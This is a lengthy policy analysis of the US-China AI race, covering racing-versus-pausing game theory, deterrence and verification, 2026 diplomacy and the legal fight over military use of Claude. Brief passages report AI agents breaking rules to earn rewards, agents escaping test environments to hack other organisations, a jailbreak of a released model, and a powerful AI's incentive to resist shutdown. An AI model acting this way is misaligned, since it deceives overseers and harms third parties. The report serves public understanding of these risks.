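A victory for political values could mean that the winner imposes its system on other countries, that others adopt it because they find it attractive, or that the winner preserves its freedoms at home. A lead in AI helps with each to a different degree.

To impose its values on China, the United States would need a degree of dominance that nuclear weapons make very hard to achieve. Military superiority might not be enough even against a weaker country. Democracy took root in West Germany and Japan after total defeat and years of occupation, but the government the United States supported in Afghanistan collapsed in 2021 after two decades of war. Amodei raises the possibility that autocracy will become unacceptable everywhere once AI is powerful enough. Even if he is right, outsiders might not be able to replace an autocracy with something better.

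In his June essay, Amodei proposes something closer to attraction. Democracies would form a coalition whose members share chips, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and speed up the approval of new drugs. Members would keep control of their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression, and less naturally aligned countries could join if they met its standards. But he also wants it to become "less and less attractive" to stay outside, and adversaries would get no chips. A poor country with no other source of compute might join because it has little choice, and then endorse the coalition's values without acting on them. China's offer of training and weather warnings is much smaller, but Xi attached no condition about how governments treat their citizens. Some governments will prefer an offer without that condition, whichever country has the better models.

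Defending a country's own freedoms requires much less than leading the world in AI. Japan, Germany and Canada are democracies without frontier AI industries to rival the American or Chinese ones, and the United States could also remain a democracy with the world's second-best AI. Democracies do need capable AI, and perhaps allies, to protect themselves against cyberattacks and military threats, so falling far behind could be dangerous. But a lead of a few months or even two years can't protect citizens from their own government, and Americans could lose their freedoms even while American companies were ahead.

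## Can racing leave every country worse off?

A country that races for a lead in AI may end up with none of the things it wanted. Rendall and colleagues name three ways this could happen: a rival could overtake the country, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the resulting AI. A war or a loss of control would harm the winner along with everyone else.

### Overtaken, at war or out of control

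Rendall and colleagues argue that the risk of being overtaken is a reason not to speed up. At most one country can win, it might not be the United States, and American talk of a race may provoke a rival that was not yet racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that the US government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government trying to win a race presumably wouldn't do. But this evidence covers only public behaviour, so it can't rule out a secret Chinese programme.

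Fear alone may be enough for a race to lead to war, even if no AI can disarm a nuclear power. Governments can count each other's missiles but can't measure the abilities of each other's AI, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. A country that is falling behind could be tempted to let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the Dead Hand, to retaliate after an attack that killed its leaders.

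Rendall and colleagues are less sure about preventive war, in which a country attacks before its rival's AI becomes too powerful to resist. Most leaders probably regard superintelligence as science fiction, and few would bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already one of the most likely places for a war between the United States and China to start.

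Loss of control is the least familiar risk. Developers train AI partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the results they want. They can see what the model does but not why, and models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI agents already knowingly break rules to earn rewards, citing reports on a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An AI far more capable than people would also have a reason to resist being shut down, since a shutdown would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

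Racing leaves less time to solve this problem and draws researchers away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes and for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such an AI could fail to gain power.

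Aschenbrenner uses the same danger as an argument for racing. He writes that only a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China doesn't attack first and the US government uses its lead to improve safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. The leading country's choices also depend on what its rival does, and game theory is a way to study such choices.

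### When safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability score and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, also between 0 and 1.

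Suppose two teams are racing, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and both know it. If enmity is 1, the follower thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it has no reason to be careful and cuts its safety to 0. The leader can then choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without losing its lead, and at that level the chance of disaster is 80%.

If enmity is 0.5, a safe win by the leader is worth half as much to the follower as a safe win of its own. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the follower. To win itself, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2. It therefore lets the leader win, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

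Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams makes a disaster more likely, and that information about capabilities can too. A team that knows exactly how far it trails its rival also knows how much safety it has to give up to catch up. This complicates arms control, which usually depends on countries knowing more about each other.

In this model, a disaster scores 0, the same as losing to a hated enemy, which is a strange way to represent human extinction.

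### When would a government choose to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a disaster be much worse than losing. Their model has two countries, and each either races to superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 when the countries are level.
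- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A country scores 1 for a safe win and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both countries pay it, whichever of them caused the catastrophe.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unpredictable the outcome is. When σ is close to 0, even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

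A country that pauses has a safety level of 1. One that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A country that races against a paused rival gains 0.15 on the capability scale, the same amount that it gives up in safety.

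Take two level countries, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win and expects to score 0.5. If one of them races, its chance of winning rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.818. But its win is now worth only 0.85 − 0.15C on average, because 15% of the time it ends in catastrophe. The country does at least as well by pausing if

0.5 ≥ 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which means that C must be at least 1.59. The general formula in the appendix to the paper, where s is the safety level of a country that races, gives the same answer:

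C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1 = 1/0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59

In this example, a country that loses safely scores 0, so the threshold means that the drop from losing to catastrophe must be at least 1.59 times the drop from winning to losing. Someone who thinks of catastrophe as extinction and of losing as life under foreign influence will easily accept this, but a leader who believes, in the Cold War phrase, "better dead than Red" will not.

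All this assumes the rival pauses. If the rival races, the same method gives a much higher threshold of 8.86. The table shows one country's expected score in each case.

| What the two countries do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This country races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| This country pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
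| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, the scores form another prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 0.28, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption. At C = 3, each country wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. They call this Trust, because the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. At C = 10, which they call Safe Harmony, each country does best by pausing even if the other races, so both pause.

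The remaining situation, Subversion, arises when one country is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both pause, so once C reaches 1.35 it pauses whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.56, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a country gives up less by being cautious when it is ahead, but its lead also gives the follower a stronger reason to take risks.

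Governments can lower the threshold without making anyone more afraid of AI. For two evenly matched countries, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers it from 1.59 to 0.81, so it helps if the loser expects to keep its independence and share in the benefits. Doubling σ to 0.2 instead would lower the threshold to 0.76, because racing then gives a less certain advantage.

### How well does the model fit the real race?

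The 15% risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Those researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from racing. The threshold for two countries that are level in the race rises to 2.9 if racing carries a 5% risk and falls to 0.6 if it carries a 30% risk.

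The model also treats a pause unusually, because one country still builds superintelligence when both pause, and it does so without risk. In reality, safety research might fail. If winning after a pause still carried a 10% risk, and racing brought the same gain in speed as before, pausing would make sense only when C was at least 6. The case for a pause therefore depends on using the time for effective safety research, and a treaty that only delayed development would do much less.

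The model has only two players, but Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects have the chips to compete today, but if more get them, the least cautious project could decide the outcome for everyone. The model also treats each country as a single player, but a president who faces an election may prefer an early success to a safer one, and American companies race against each other as well as against China. Finally, the model stops when one country gets superintelligence, but the loser might still build its own and lose control of it.

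The model leaves out cheating, since each country either pauses or doesn't, but a real government would have to guess whether its rival was really pausing. With the scores for C = 3, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to be pausing. At C = 2, that threshold rises to 79%. A government that fears catastrophe less therefore needs stronger evidence that its rival is keeping to the deal.

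Roussel and colleagues believe governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would make a pause more likely. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. They also cite the declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office. The evidence shows that official concern can rise quickly, but gives little reason to expect it to keep rising.

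### Sabotage, reassurance or inspection?

Governments that want to avoid a race can try to make racing fail, make losing less frightening, or agree to slow down and check on each other.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage would deter countries from trying to dominate the world through AI. If one country tried, its rivals would disable the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country would have no reason to race against a paused rival if sabotage cancelled all the speed it gained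 by racing.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reply by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, criticises deterrence by sabotage. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but no country has said which training run would count as a bid for dominance, and an important advance in algorithms might not be visible from outside. A developer could keep copies of its weights in several places, so destroying one data centre might only delay it. The victim would also have nuclear weapons and a reason to retaliate. Sabotage might still deter a slow and obvious project, but relying on it to reduce the danger of losing control of AI would increase the danger of war.

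Patell and Guest want the United States to adopt a strategy of restraint, convincing other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made that easy. This is meant to protect Americans, because a rival that expects to be subjugated may attack first. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, restraint lowers W.

Such a promise is hard to believe. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from subjugating its rival and lose 10 in reputation by breaking its word. It would promise restraint, wait until its AI was powerful enough, and then break the promise. Sacrifices made in advance don't help much, since an aggressive government would make them too if they kept its rival from attacking in the meantime. The penalty has to depend on whether the government later breaks its promise, and it has to be larger than 100. Patell and Guest suggest placing American assets in escrow,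 which the United States would lose if it broke its promise, but they doubt that the assets could be valuable enough. A sincere president may also have a successor with different aims.

However, restraint can help even if it doesn't fully reassure the rival. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first and a 40% chance that it would then subjugate China. Multiplying these gives a 10% risk of subjugation. If American restraint cuts the 40% to 20%, the risk falls to 5%, and starting a war to avoid it makes even less sense. That is the best argument for restraint, and it makes imperfect measures worth having. They would need to cover private companies too, because a rival may see a company's achievements as state power, as Chinese military researchers did when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system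 mastered the board game Go.

An agreement to slow down would deal with the race itself, but each side would have to check that the other was complying. Patell and Guest write that inspectors would need to establish both that a country's known AI systems lack the forbidden abilities or won't use them, and that it has no secret systems. The first is difficult because a developer that opens its models to inspectors might reveal how to build them, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo safety training after the inspectors leave. The second would probably require tracking large amounts of compute to rule out hidden data centres. Researchers have proposed chips that enforce such limits themselves, but these could take several years to develop.

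Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. Tracking compute can therefore delay its development, but not forever. Proposals for an international agency or a single world project resemble the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

They are more hopeful about safety research, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Sharing methods for controlling AI would work the same way and wouldn't require inspectors. But laboratories would have to decide which methods make AI safer without also making it more capable.

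### What have governments agreed?

In May 2026, during a visit by Trump to China, the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI. They had held talks in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed later that year that people should keep control over nuclear weapons, but did not formally discuss AI risks for the next two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose of the new talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a goal the two governments can share while they compete.

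Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. The White House version uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese version uses "AI", even though the White House had announced that both sides would use Trump's term. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts considered these steps important because they set up working groups that could help keep disputes from escalating.

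When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reportedly agreed on limits to military AI. The account comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. Bessent also spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", which is much broader than major operations. An officer who approves a list of targets chosen by AI might satisfy even the broader version.

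At the same summit, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Other efforts include more countries but not the United States and China, the two that matter most. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al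 Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

| Step | What it commits anyone to do | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Whether the talks should lead to any limits |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a line of communication | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
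| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Keep a person involved in major military actions, by Bessent's account | What involvement means, and how anyone would check |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
| Guterres's appeal, November 2026 | Nothing | Whether countries will respond |

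None of these steps slows down AI development or lets one country inspect another's, so they barely change the incentives in the race models. The incident channel could still prevent a war. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident, and a call from Washington might help. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. A government that fears embarrassment may also wait too long to call.

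*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the dialogue modest. Technical experts would exchange good practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without negotiating an arms-control treaty, and the two governments would keep export controls off the agenda. This is probably the easiest kind of cooperation to start, and it fits the argument that safety research benefits both sides. But it would not address the chip dispute, and Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

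## Who decides about frontier AI now, governments or companies?

A deal between Washington and Beijing to slow AI development would work only if each government could make its own companies comply. The US government has no general power to do that. American companies decide which models to train and release, and officials influence them through contracts, export licences and informal pressure. The Chinese state has much more control over its companies, and the European Union (EU) can restrict what any company sells in Europe.

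### Who makes each decision in the United States

| Decision | Who decides | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a frontier model | The company | Money, chips and electricity |
| Release it | The company | Government pressure, and occasionally a direct restriction |
| Use it in war or policing | The government agency | The law, and whether a company will supply the model |
| Sell it abroad | The Commerce Department for advanced chips, mostly the company for access to models | Export rules and sanctions |
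| See it before the public does | The company | A voluntary federal testing programme that companies feel pressure to join |

No US federal law requires a company to get permission before training a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to be more open about their safety procedures and serious incidents. Anthropic supported these laws, but Amodei now thinks transparency isn't enough and wants binding rules.

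Cloud providers also have some control. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from large providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which can spot and report problems that the government can't see.

### Soft nationalisation

Nationalisation usually means that the state takes ownership of a company. Soft nationalisation is growing government control over privately owned AI companies without a takeover. Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, expects the United States to move through three stages:

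1. **Visibility.** Companies report on their models, large computing clusters and safety incidents, and the government tests the models.
2. **Conditional permission.** The government gains a say over some releases, over who may use the riskiest models, and over whether companies may publish the weights.
3. **Operational integration.** Companies develop classified models in secure facilities and come to depend on military and intelligence contracts. The government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.

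Triolo thinks the government would seriously consider a full takeover only if these measures failed or after a crisis. Four things could push it further in that direction: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learned about too late, military dependence on AI, or a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization", which Triolo interprets as contingency planning.

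The first stage began under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but leading developers have since voluntarily let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. The stages don't have to come in order. Congress has never passed a law on the first two, but the National Security Agency (NSA) has reportedly begun operational integration, using an Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

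### The dispute over military use of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, signed a two-year contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

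Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI for either purpose, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about who sets the limits.

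On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

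Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines, but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". One company's refusal does little to restrain the military if a competitor will supply a similar model.

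Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. But the company's two limits existed only in its contracts. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to find out and then persuade a court to intervene.

### Two courts, two answers

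The department excluded Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) listed in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Only that court can hear challenges under one of the laws, so the company had to sue in two places.

The older law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic didn't fit this description and that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who had called the company an unacceptable threat wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here". Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the department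 could choose any supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The other law, from 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit let this second exclusion stand while the case continued (*Order*, 2026). On 25 September, a panel of the court upheld it two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

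The two rulings depend partly on when a company can affect its model. Lin emphasised that Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that motives didn't matter under the 2018 law. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

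Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so this reasoning could apply to any of them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis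 for a prediction. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war. This is a good argument against letting a company decide how the military fights, but it depends heavily on what counts as lawful. Congress wrote most of the relevant laws before this technology existed, and the department usually interprets them first, often in secret. Congress could settle the two disputed uses by passing a law, which would take the decision away from both Hegseth and Amodei.

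### Mythos, Fable 5 and early access

Anthropic made the most important release decision of the year by itself. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would provide Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to selected organisations for defensive work instead of releasing it to everyone. The company briefed senior officials first. Within weeks, the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, even though the government was still arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk.

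Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that by holding back its model, Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That premise doesn't imply that the government has to make the decision, since Anthropic acted without an order. But Anthropic could restrict only its own model, and a competitor with an equally capable one could have released it the next day.

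In June, Trump signed an executive order that rejected a licensing system for such models and created a voluntary 30-day process through which companies can let federal agencies test them before release. The process includes classified benchmarks and protection for company secrets. Companies still decide whether to take part and whether to release a model, but several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects them to provide early access and consult it about major launches. A company that wants federal contracts, export approvals or help with power supplies has good reasons to volunteer.

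The government went further with Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public. Around the middle of the year, it had access temporarily restricted after Anthropic had judged the model ready for release. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak the model but offered no specifics. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the issue was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions.

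Amazon had reason to know about such a flaw, because it supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to its models. It is also a major investor in Anthropic and develops its own models, so it has competing interests. If a cloud provider's warning can lead to restrictions on a customer's model, there should be a procedure for checking the warning and letting the developer respond. Triolo thinks officials and companies improvised the decision, and that nobody has clearly established who had the authority to make it. That is worrying even if the jailbreak was serious, since the next dispute may involve a more dangerous model and leave less time to decide.

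Ownership could give the government another kind of influence. The Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Trump took an interest in public stakes in AI companies in early June, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, according to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). Supporters mostly present such stakes as a way to share the gains from AI. A 5% stake wouldn't let officials outvote the other shareholders, and a non-voting stake would give them no formal say. The bigger risk is a conflict of interest. A government that owns shares in a company, buys its products and regulates it may regulate it leniently, or use one role to get its way in another.

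### How China steers its companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, but they depend on the state at nearly every step. Model registration and required security reviews let officials demand changes before a release. State-owned companies are building large data centres and buying AI for industry, which gives the government influence over the supply of compute and the demand for models. National plans set priorities, and officials can give companies informal instructions. A developer that ignored either could lose its approval, its chips and some of its biggest customers, even if the state owned no share in it.

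Triolo calls this "state steering" and argues that seizing the companies would damage what makes them useful. They compete for engineers who can move abroad or start their own businesses, and they need the freedom to try new designs quickly. Chinese officials seem to recognise this. Policy documents call for better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy.

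These documents are better evidence of which tools the state has than of how often it uses them on an unwilling AI company. But it has used its power against other technology companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing on the stock market two days before trading was due to start, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. Ant was planning to raise about $34 billion. The state did not nationalise Ant, but other founders could easily conclude that criticising regulators was risky.

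China's government would be more likely to take over an AI company if the company became indispensable and resisted instructions, if a model caused a major security or political crisis, or if war broke out over Taiwan. Evidence that American companies had reached a dangerous level of capability could also prompt it to act. Even then, Triolo expects it to start with tighter licensing, mandatory access and control over chips. He therefore thinks China is closer than the United States to effective state control, but further from formal nationalisation than many Americans assume.

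He also finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm, but the finding complicates the common view that American AI companies are independent and Chinese ones are arms of the state. The NSA's use of Anthropic's engineers has increased Chinese suspicion of American companies, and China's steering of its own companies increases American suspicion of them. These suspicions give each government a reason to bring its own companies closer.

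### What the European Union can block

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

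The Commission therefore has a power over commercial releases that no American agency clearly has, but only within Europe. It can't stop an American company from training a model in Texas or using it internally. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so the Commission couldn't have settled the dispute over Claude. Its influence depends on how much companies want European customers, and a company that expected a long investigation could delay its model's release there.

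The first major test may come soon. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, Reuters reported this month, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers begin only after some of the most dangerous work has been done.

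### Proposals for settling who decides

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since made more specific proposals, which differ on who would make the final decision.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Who has the final decision |
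| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, June 2026 (in force) | Early access for government testers | The company |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Sale of general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission, subject to the courts |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Release of frontier models | The US government, after outside testing |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Risky training, and the use of new models to build their successors | The US government |
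| OpenAI, November 2026 | How far AI may exceed human ability | The companies, unless a government enforces their agreement |

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need approval before they can carry passengers. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. The testers could work for a public agency or for government-authorised private organisations. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, which is a concern for his company because the president has called it "Radical Left".

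Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further by proposing to place evaluators inside the companies, let government block risky training, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training matters because a model can be dangerous before its release, especially if the company already uses it for AI research. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

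The wait would be a real sacrifice. The length of tasks that AI can do currently doubles every 3.6 months by METR's measure, so 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths of a doubling. If the wait delayed the next model by its full length, it would use up at least half of a four-month lead over China. The delay would probably be shorter, because people could keep working on the next model during the wait, but each new generation could bring another wait.

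David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge has some force, since large companies can pay for tests and in-house evaluators more easily than small ones, and Anthropic would gain if the rules slowed its rivals. But a high compute threshold would spare small developers, and a power to block training would affect Anthropic before almost anyone else. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by setting the threshold itself and not letting companies choose their own evaluators.

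OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Whoever judged the safeguards would in effect decide whether a company could go further. If the companies judged one another, they would all have a commercial interest in the result. Giving the job to a government agency would make the agreement work much like a licensing system.

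The limits also need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can reward cheating.

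## What are the dangers of control by a state?

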